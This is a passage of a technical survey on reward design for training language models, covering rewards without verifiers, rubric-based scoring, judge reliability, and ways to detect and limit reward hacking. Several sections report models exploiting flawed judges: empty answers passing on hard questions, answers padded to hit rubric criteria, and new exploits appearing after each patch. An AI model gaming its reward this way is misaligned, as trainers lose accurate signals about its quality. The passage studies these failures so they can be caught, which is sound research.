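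Exploitation happened only on hard questions because GRPO gives a passing answer more weight when fewer others in its group pass. If an empty answer is the only one of eight to pass, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65. If six of the eight pass, each passing answer gets about +0.58. A judge's flaw therefore does the most harm on hard questions, which are the ones builders most want for training.

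Lyu and colleagues had to plant the strings through earlier training to see this. Without planting, their model wrote one in only 19 of 174,760 responses and control runs showed no exploitation, though a longer run gives a model more chances to write one. The experiments also used one small model and mathematics questions with whole-number answers, so the results may not carry over to answers in words.

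Before training, a builder can easily estimate the risk by running the suspicious strings past the judge, sampling a few thousand responses from the starting model, and multiplying the rate at which the judge accepts the strings by the rate at which the model produces them. Some judges leave little to exploit. The specialised judge xVerify accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model from 2026, accepted essentially only one of them.

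### Training without a verifier

Zhou and colleagues remove the judge. The model reasons about a question as usual, and the software then inserts the stored answer where the model's own would have gone. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the stored answer after that reasoning.

Suppose the right answer is 6. The model gives "6" a probability of 0.7 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, and these probabilities are the rewards. With a verifier, the model would instead sample an answer and earn 1 if it was correct or 0 if it wasn't. The first line of reasoning would still earn 0.7 on average, so the two methods give the same expected reward when only one answer string is correct. Using the probability is less noisy because it removes the randomness of sampling the final answer. It also takes only one extra pass through the model being trained, with no second model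 in memory.

The update also directly raises the probability of the stored answer. Earlier methods of this type gave this part of the update full weight after every attempt. Even if the model's reasoning ended with "a total of 7 apples", they still trained it to write "6" next. Zhou and colleagues weight this part by the same probability they use as the reward, so bad reasoning contributes little.

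Fractional rewards should also help with two earlier problems. When a question is so hard that a verifier would fail all eight attempts, the probabilities still differ between attempts, so the group gives some training signal. On a multiple-choice question where the reasoning leaves the model undecided, every attempt gets a reward of about 0.25, so comparing attempts within the group doesn't favor lucky guesses. Lucky guesses can still be rewarded if the model commits to a random letter during its reasoning.

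The results roughly match those from training with a judge. On MMLU-Pro, Zhou and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2%, against 65.9% when trained with Ma and colleagues' judge. The 4-billion version scored 63.5% against 63.0%, and the 1.7-billion version 46.9% against 47.0%. That judge is one of the weaker ones in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so training with a better one might have beaten Zhou and colleagues' results.

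Training without a verifier still requires a correct stored answer, and that answer must be short. If the model gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.33 for a five-token answer and about two in ten billion for a 100-token answer. Zhou and colleagues kept only answers of fewer than seven tokens. Longer answers usually need rubrics. Alternative wordings are a smaller problem, since scores improved slightly when the team added equivalent forms of each answer in mathematics.

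### What a short answer leaves out

Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that the model can already produce, so it is a poor way to teach facts the model has never seen. For *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built 15 professional tasks whose answers depend on private conventions, such as dividing by 235 instead of the usual 240. With identical instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 68% of its attempts when it had a few kilobytes of notes on the conventions and 0% without them. On one task, the team supplied plausible but wrong notes, and all five attempts failed.

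Tian and colleagues designed the tasks to need the notes, so the 0% is unsurprising, and they didn't train a model. The tasks still show a risk for people building training tasks in finance, where firms define measures differently. A question can have an exact answer and a perfect verifier, yet reward only those who know the firm's convention. Training on it without the notes would teach a model either nothing or one firm's number as if it were general. Builders can avoid this by putting the convention in the question or supplying the document that states it.

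Builders remove much of the need for judgement earlier, when they prepare the questions. Dropping ambiguous questions removes the cases on which competent doctors or analysts would disagree. An examination case also gives the relevant findings in one paragraph, while a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Chen and colleagues' scheme gives a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0.1, so "I can't tell without a blood test" would presumably score no higher than a confident mistake, and training would favour committing to a diagnosis.

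It is unclear how far the gains carry over to practice. The scores in the comparison table come mostly from examination questions, many of them multiple-choice even where the training questions were open. Chen and colleagues took their training problems from the same two examination collections that supply two of their main tests, so part of the improvement may be familiarity with the style of those exams. Their models from before and after the reinforcement learning stage differ by 4.1 points on the tests. Doctors could grade both models' advice on records of real consultations, without knowing which model wrote it, to show whether that difference matters for patients.

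## Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics

Comparing a page of medical advice with a short stored answer cannot show whether the advice is good. The advice may need several facts and a warning, it must not contain dangerous mistakes, and many differently worded replies could be good. A rubric makes such a reply scorable by splitting "good" into criteria that a model judge can check separately.

### From criteria to a reward

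A builder works through five steps for each question:

1. List what a good answer contains. Each criterion should be specific enough to rule on without further knowledge. "Names a CT scan without contrast dye as the most sensitive test for this kind of stone" works better than "recommends the right test".
2. Give each criterion a weight that reflects its importance.
3. Add criteria for errors, such as recommending a dangerous dose, with weights of their own.
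4. Have a model judge rule yes or no on each criterion for each of the model's attempts.
5. Combine the rulings into one number.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula for step 5:

reward = (weights of the positive criteria met + weights of the errors avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose the positive criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and one possible error has a weight of 4, for a total of 14. The table also shows a second common formula, which *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes. It subtracts the weights of the errors committed and divides by the total of the positive weights alone, here 10.

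| Answer | Credit for avoided errors | Errors subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first and third criteria, commits the error | 7/14 = 0.50 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| The same without the error | 11/14 = 0.79 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Adds the missing point but keeps the error | 10/14 = 0.71 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Blank | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0/10 = 0 |

Removing the error gains 4 points and adding the missing point gains 3, so the weights determine which improvement training favours. If a verifier accepted only perfect answers, the first three answers would all fail, and a group of only these three would provide no training signal. The first formula gives +0.12 to the answer without the error, +0.05 to the more complete one and −0.17 to the weakest.

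The two formulas rank the answers to a question identically. Standard GRPO also produces the same update with either formula, because the scores differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which cancel out. The choice matters if the software uses the raw score, for example to drop questions that the model already answers well. The first formula would give a model that wrote nothing a score of 29%.

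Adding up points can also reward a dangerous answer. One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric gives the most points for using the formula and recommending 150 units, and additional points for showing the calculation, using the patient's data and interpreting his test results. With the weights from the paper's training runs, an answer that recommended all 780 units could earn up to 51% of the points.

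Yu and colleagues prevent this by marking some criteria as essential. If an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its reward is zero. The answer with the overdose would then get no reward. On hard questions, however, this rule will often give every attempt zero, which brings back the groups with no training signal that partial credit was meant to avoid.

Error criteria also need consistent wording. The bicarbonate rubric lists as an error that the answer "does not mention" the risk of correcting too fast, while a chemistry rubric in the same paper lists as an error that it "must not" make a certain assumption. If the judge answers yes, the answer is bad in the first case and good in the second, yet both criteria have a weight of −1. Whichever sign the software uses, one of them rewards the wrong behaviour unless someone rewrites it. Gunjal and colleagues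 say they phrase errors as things avoided. When they removed the error criteria in one experiment, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models write weak error criteria because anticipating common failures takes human experience.

### What a rubric adds to one overall score

The simplest alternative to a rubric is to ask a model judge for a score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the one trained with 1-to-10 scores. On GPQA's science questions, it scored 7% higher, also in relative terms. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than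 rubrics written for each question.

A smaller experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers, without rewards | 20.4% |
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score from a judge that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

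Compared with the plain overall score, a reference answer added 7.8 points, a rubric added 8.1, and the two together added 12.0. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats scoring against a reference, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. The GPQA result mostly avoids this problem because those questions have stored answers, and the gain there was much smaller.

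The criteria seem to matter more than how they are weighted and combined. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, without a formula. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, which may be noise but gives no reason to spend much time on weights. Rubrics may therefore help mainly by listing what the judge should look for, which would also explain why they helped most with the weakest judge. With Qwen-7B as the judge, the trained model scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, while with GPT-4o-mini it scored 27.9% and 25.3%.

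The single-score version also needs fewer judgements. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so judging each criterion separately for 16 attempts takes about 120 judgements per question instead of 16. Separate judgements let a builder trace a low score to a particular criterion, but the model in training doesn't get that detail, because every word of an attempt still gets the same credit.

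### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench is the best-known rubric collection written by experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation and 185 per physician. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians worked in 60 countries and that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third below their average.

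The survey calls the cost of expert rubrics prohibitive but gives no price. If a physician spent half an hour on each conversation at $150 an hour, the rate in Foody's pricing example, the 5,000 rubrics would cost $375,000, or $75 each. At that price, rubrics for the 20,000 medical questions in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment would cost $1.5 million. The team instead had GPT-4o write them from reference answers, asking for 7 to 20 criteria per question. The model averaged 7.5, so it usually wrote close to the minimum.

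A team can also ask experts for less work. For *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as keeping the names and dates from the original question, and tested the judge against expert grades before training.

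| Who writes the rubric | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, for each question | About $75 a question, on the assumptions above | Too expensive for very large collections |
| Experts, once | Grading about 100 examples | One short rubric has to suit every question |
| A model with a reference answer | A model call, plus the reference answer | Inherits gaps in the reference |
| A model alone | A model call | May reward surface features |
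| A model, with revisions during training | Model calls throughout training | Scores from different stages aren't comparable |

In Gunjal and colleagues' results, rubrics written by a model with a reference answer did about as well as physicians' own, which is surprising because the test also used physicians' rubrics. But Chen and colleagues' survey cites a benchmark of 1,147 deliberately hard comparisons, on which judges became 27% more accurate on average when human rubrics replaced model-written ones. The model-written criteria focused on format and length and often missed unstated requirements such as safety. In another study, naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 42.9%, from 55.6% without a rubric. Builders should check a sample of rubrics against expert verdicts, even if the average rubric looks good.

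### How closely judges agree with experts

People who judge stories agree with each other about as often as Scale Labs' law and finance experts did, roughly 80% of the time. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026), three professional annotators chose the better of two stories, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. When they split, one of the three possible pairs of annotators still agreed, so two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average (0.708 + 0.292/3).

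Some judges come close to this level. In one project the survey describes, clinicians wrote the rubrics, and model judges agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agreed with one another. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, report that their best judge matched human preferences on 82.3% of a set of Chinese comparisons. The team had used other strong model judges to help flag obvious mistakes in the human labels, which may have raised the score a little.

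Rubrics can also help people agree, as the survey notes, because everyone then looks for the same things. But experts who agree on whether an answer meets ten criteria may still disagree about whether it is good.

Easy tests can make a judge look better than it is. Gunjal and colleagues compared answers approved by clinicians with copies that a model had deliberately made worse, and rubrics helped judges of every size to pick the original. In training, however, a judge has to rank several real attempts whose faults were not introduced on purpose. Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. In one study in the survey, they approved up to half of the wrong answers from that family. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that judges sometimes credit a criterion even when the answer lacks the required information. A model in training could learn to exploit this error.

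### Writing criteria for a pair of answers

In Jia and colleagues' method, a judge writes the criteria after seeing the answers. For each question, the software picks one of the model's attempts at random, and the judge compares every other attempt with it. The judge lists how the two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria about those differences and rates the other attempt on each from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The score is the weighted average. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the ratings are +2, −1 and 0, the score is (6 − 2 + 0)/6 = 0.67. A program adds or subtracts a fixed amount for requirements it can check exactly, such as a word limit.

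This approach avoids using criteria on points that both answers cover. On a benchmark of human preferences, the judge was right 90.7% of the time with the full method and 86.2% when it wrote criteria from the question alone. Written guidelines tell the judge how to choose and weight criteria, and the team improved them by testing revisions against about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The method does not require training the judge.

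The team then trained copies of one in-house model, changing only the reward. The average score over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with rubrics that score each answer separately, and 71.3 with pairwise rubrics. Nearly three-quarters of the gain from pairwise rubrics over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The other four gained about one point on average, though one of them, EQ-Bench, fell from 82.2 to 81.2. These results support a modest advantage for pairwise rubrics.

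### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves. If all 16 attempts at a question meet a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average. *RARE* (2026) describes a method that replaces these saturated criteria during training and keeps the rest. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers, partly because a team that buys rubrics from a stronger model pays for every call and the rubrics are limited by that model's abilities.

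Motwani and colleagues keep the criteria but introduce them one at a time, in a curriculum. They found that when a model trains on one criterion, such as a coherent plot, its score on that criterion keeps rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaks after about 100 steps and then falls. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps, or every 50 for health questions. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

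The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the method doesn't need a stronger model. It compares every pair of attempts on every active criterion, and an attempt's reward is its weighted share of wins. With 8 attempts there are 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per question. Scoring each attempt separately on each criterion would take 104 judgments.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The first results column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 judged the trained model's fiction better than the starting model's. The other two give the reported improvement on HealthBench and on a subset of it whose criteria several physicians had confirmed.

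| Training reward | Fiction wins | HealthBench | Confirmed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, separate scores | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Rubric for each question | not tested | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Curriculum, separate scores | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Curriculum, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Most of the gain comes from comparisons in fiction and from the curriculum in health. Motwani and colleagues attribute this difference to the criteria. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a drug's side effects without seeing another answer, but whether a plot is clear is easier to decide by comparison. One weakness of the health result is that the team derived its 13 training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, which also determine the test score. On the full benchmark, the advantage over rubrics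 written for each question was only about one point.

The three annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, so the improvement in fiction isn't just an artifact of using models as judges. The annotators didn't compare the curriculum with a fixed rubric, but GPT-5.2 did, and it preferred the curriculum's stories 71.4% of the time. Models trained with the criteria in three random orders won between 74% and 81% of fiction comparisons against the starting model, so the gain doesn't seem to require a carefully chosen order.

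### Adding rubrics to exact checks

Many tasks have parts that a program can check and parts that need judgement. A question about a chart may have one correct number, but a good answer also reads the axes properly and follows instructions. Yu and colleagues use their extract-and-compare method for every criterion that allows it, and a judge scores the rest 0, 0.5 or 1.

They compared this reward with one based only on final answers, on each of their three image collections. Rubrics raised the average test score from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The starting model scored about 73.5, so the final-answer reward alone accounted for most of the improvement.

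Bansal and colleagues combine their four expert criteria with a score for how high a search engine ranks the documents containing the answer. With a pass-or-fail reward, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups of eight attempts, compared with 44% for the combined reward. The combined reward also improved the share of questions with an answer in the top three search results by up to 6% over pass-or-fail training, as measured by a program. Although the paper is about finance, the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the rubric captures financial judgement.

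### What a list of criteria misses

In the worked example, a competent answer that meets all three criteria and avoids the error scores 14/14, and a brilliant one can't score higher. Rubrics separate bad answers from acceptable ones better than they separate good ones from excellent ones. A builder can add harder criteria, but only if someone knows what an excellent answer would contain.

Fixed weights also handle trade-offs badly. A frightened patient may need a short answer with one clear instruction, while a specialist may want every alternative. A rubric that gives completeness a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 2 makes the same trade-off for both. Weighting criteria separately also treats their contributions as independent, but a clear explanation of a treatment plan is of little use if the plan is wrong. Essential criteria fix that case, but they don't settle how much of one quality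 to give up for another in general.

In a benchmark described in Chen and colleagues' survey, rubric scores on expert legal tasks had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, while comparing answers in pairs gave 0.908 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A judge comparing two answers can weigh everything at once, including qualities that nobody wrote down. Pairwise judgments are harder to audit, though, because the judge can prefer one memo over another without giving a reason that a lawyer could check.

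The survey also cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some standard of quality that the list does not track at all. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the proof does not show that people hold such a standard, and a rubric written for a single question has to cover much less than one meant for every task.

Originality is hard to score with a rubric, because a rubric can list only what its author thought of in advance. A new argument or an unusual story may be good for reasons the rubric omits, and training would then favour a conventional answer that covers the listed points. Adding the criterion "is original" leaves the decision to the judge's taste. Even expert readers of creative writing agree only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6 in a study that Motwani and colleagues cite, so there may be no settled standard for the judge to learn.

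## Finding out whether a rubric reward is being exploited

A rising score during rubric training can come from better answers or from reward hacking, and a trainer needs a second measurement that the training doesn't optimise to tell which. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues designed one at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They distinguish a bad judge, which credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, from a bad rubric, which leaves out part of what makes an answer good.

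### One judge for training, three for evaluation

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. They did four training runs, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each field. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the model's answers to 300 other prompts from the same field. The panel's grades never affected the reward, so the model couldn't learn to exploit the panel's errors.

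To choose the training judges, the team compared several candidates with the panel's majority verdict. The paper calls the two kinds of error rates, but with the agreement figure they add up to 100, so they are shares of all rulings. A trainer needs to know what share of the judge's credits are wrong. The last column estimates this by assuming that the panel found 30% of criteria met. (The panel scored the untrained model at 25% in medicine and 30% in science.)

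| Training judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses | Credits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 17% |

The panel makes mistakes too. The team compared each judge with about 3,200 expert rulings per field, using a score that averages performance on passes and fails. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak judge is therefore closer to the panel members when all are compared with experts than when it is compared with the panel's rulings. The panel members also agreed with one another on 95–97% of rulings, so they may share errors that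 experts wouldn't make.

### The exploitation rate

The exploitation rate is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but didn't 25 steps earlier. If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 130 of them, the rate is 65%. The measure is cautious because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member approves it.

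With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge's score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and rose about 25 points. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Those rates are not far above the shares of wrong credits in the table, so they may mostly reflect ordinary judging errors rather than anything the model learned.

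The rate can also rise without any increase in exploitation. Suppose the judge's random errors produce 60 wrong new credits in every 25 steps, while genuine new credits fall from 90 to 30 because the model has little left to learn. The rate then rises from 40% to 67%, although the number of wrong credits has not changed. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of wrong credits as well as their share, and for a score on an independent test.

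The team ran such a test on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its table gives 19%). The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

These checks are affordable if one call grades a whole rubric, as it did here. Grading 300 answers with three judges at 19 checkpoints takes 17,100 calls, while the medical training run needed about a million. If each of those 17,100 calls costs 20 times as much as a training call, the checks add about a third to the cost of grading.

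### Three ways a judge misapplies a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types of error. One of the study's medical criteria requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented to illustrate each type of error.

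- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The answer states that plasma rises more than red cells but doesn't mention dilution, and the judge accepts half of the requirement as the whole.
- **Implied content treated as stated (34.6%).** The answer mentions that blood tests often show less haemoglobin in pregnancy. The judge fills in the explanation itself.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer notes that pregnancy increases the amount of blood in the body. This is the right topic but a different claim.

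The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The grading instructions already told both judges to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so telling them this doesn't prevent partial credit. Splitting the pregnancy criterion into one about plasma and one about dilution would probably help more, though the team didn't test this.

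### A check that needs no judges

A trainer who can't afford a panel can use what the paper calls the self-internalization gap. It takes three steps:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Measure how probable the model finds those answers, token by token, with the rubric in its instructions and without it.
3. Subtract the average log-probability with the rubric from the average without it.

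If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. As the model learns during training to write such answers unprompted, the gap shrinks towards zero. When it stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric is meant to teach.

Across the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked in the middle of training, while the training judge's score was still rising at the end. In the medical runs with three model sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when relying on the training judge.

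The method works because the model could already write good answers by the rubric's standard before training. In medicine, the untrained model scored 75% with the panel when its instructions included the rubric, while the weak-judge run never got above 38% without the rubric. Much of the training therefore seems to teach the model which points a rubric is likely to contain. This also limits the check, because the gap measures closeness to the rubric, not whether the rubric is good.

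### When accurate judging still makes answers worse

The team next compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model. When the three panel members used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts. When the same three judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
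|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of disclaimer criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of criteria on errors and unwanted content that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

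Answers that met more presence criteria were longer and contained more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The trained model therefore seems to make more mistakes mainly because it makes more claims. These are correlations, and the team didn't retrain the model with different rubrics to test the explanation.

The judges without the rubrics weren't neutral, either. Their instructions were to rate five qualities, including conciseness and factual correctness, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. A trainer who values coverage might weigh the two answers differently. These judges also preferred the original much less often on HealthBench questions, choosing it for 57% of the prompts with a clear verdict. No doctor compared the answers, so the study shows that two model-based standards conflict. The growing number of wrong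 claims is the best reason to side with the judges who didn't use the rubrics.

### Telling a bad judge from a bad rubric

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus the judge's biases plus random noise. In that description, exploitation means that the bias term grows during training. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest another term, for the difference between meeting the rubric perfectly and answering well. Three scores, tracked through training, help to locate the fault:

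| Training judge | Strong judges with the rubric | Strong judges without it | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Rise | None visible |
| Rises | Level off or fall | Level off or fall | Bad judge |
| Rises | Rise | Fall | Bad rubric |

Whether each score rises or falls matters more than its level. A strict judge may always score 20 points below a lenient one, but a constant difference can't make one score fall while the other rises.

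A trainer can check for faults in both the judge and the rubric before training. The tool *RubricRobustness* damages answers a judge has already graded, by reversing statements, removing parts or adding off-topic text, to test whether the judge detects the changes. If a criterion requires a statement, reversing that statement mainly tests the judge. Padding mostly tests the rubric, since a judge that applies the rubric correctly will not penalize padding unless a criterion covers relevance or length.

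### Better judges, penalties and stricter scoring

On the seven-point scale, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. This is the best-supported remedy for a bad judge, but it doesn't fix the rubric. Even the most successful run, in science, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when judges didn't use the rubrics.

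There is little evidence that adding negative criteria fixes a one-sided rubric, though it is the obvious remedy. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing negative criteria but didn't do so, and Gunjal and colleagues' model scored the same with and without error criteria. The form of the criterion may matter. If a criterion requires an answer to contain no incorrect statements, the answer loses the same number of points for one error as for ten. The untrained medical model met criteria of this type only 36% of the time, so in many answers further errors would not have lowered the score. A deduction for each error would keep discouraging them, if the judge can count errors reliably.

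Yu and colleagues changed the scoring software to give no reward to answers that failed an essential criterion, exceeded a length limit or repeated themselves in a loop. For picture questions, they also hid the image from the judge so that it couldn't fill in details the answer had omitted or only implied. Their small gain over final-answer rewards doesn't show how much any single rule contributed.

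### Dropping criteria at random

A model can exploit a criterion more easily if meeting it earns the same credit at every training step. For example, a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary may satisfy "well organised" on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, therefore removes a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scores all attempts at a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. The method adds no calls because the judge already grades all the criteria in one call.

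They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from other collections. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
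| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the score peaks. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its best with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, the best scores with and without dropout are nearly tied, so a trainer who tracked a stronger judge and kept the best checkpoint would have gained almost nothing from dropout. It helps most when the trainer doesn't know when to stop training.

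Scale Labs presented the method in September 2026 as a one-line fix that needs almost no extra compute. It does need little compute, but the medical gains may be noise. The largest, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without it. A second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1%. Nearly every other result comes from a single run. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing because they are larger than the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs.

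Dropping too many criteria also hurts. At 60% dropout, the medical score was half a point below training without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria state the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability 50% removes both only a quarter of the time, while dropping them together removes the requirement half the time. Dropping near-duplicates together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons, but in the one setting with two runs of each version, ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair.

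Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, proposed in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which gives more weight in training to the criteria that the current model can learn most from. In their medical test, it scored 1.2 points below no intervention, possibly because the criteria on which attempts differ most are also the ones the model is learning to exploit. They tested a simplified version, so the result may not hold for the full method.

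### Attacking the rubric before training

A trainer can also look for omissions by trying to write bad answers that earn full marks. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. For a question about the capital of France, a rubric might check only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that says Paris is in Asia would pass. One model writes such an answer, another confirms that the flaw is serious, and a third revises the rubric. The software keeps the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

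On nine sets of human-labelled or otherwise known preferences, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one pass. The next best method, from *Chasing the Tail*, scored 74.0%. Its criteria separate excellent answers from very good ones, on the theory that training does most damage where the reward doesn't distinguish among the best answers. The RubricArmor paper also reports the best results after training in 13 of 15 settings. But a model still judges which flaws are serious, so an error that all the models miss stays in the rubric.

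Attacks run before training can only anticipate what the trained model will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) draws new criteria from comparisons between answers while training continues. This should help with exploits that appear late, but each fix may just lead the model to another exploit. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that blocked one kind of empty answer, and each time the model went on to exploit a different kind. The judges in those runs compared answers with a stored reference. Nobody has run the same experiment with rubrics, which give a model many more ways to score well with a poor answer.

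## Building checkable tasks from legal and financial analysis

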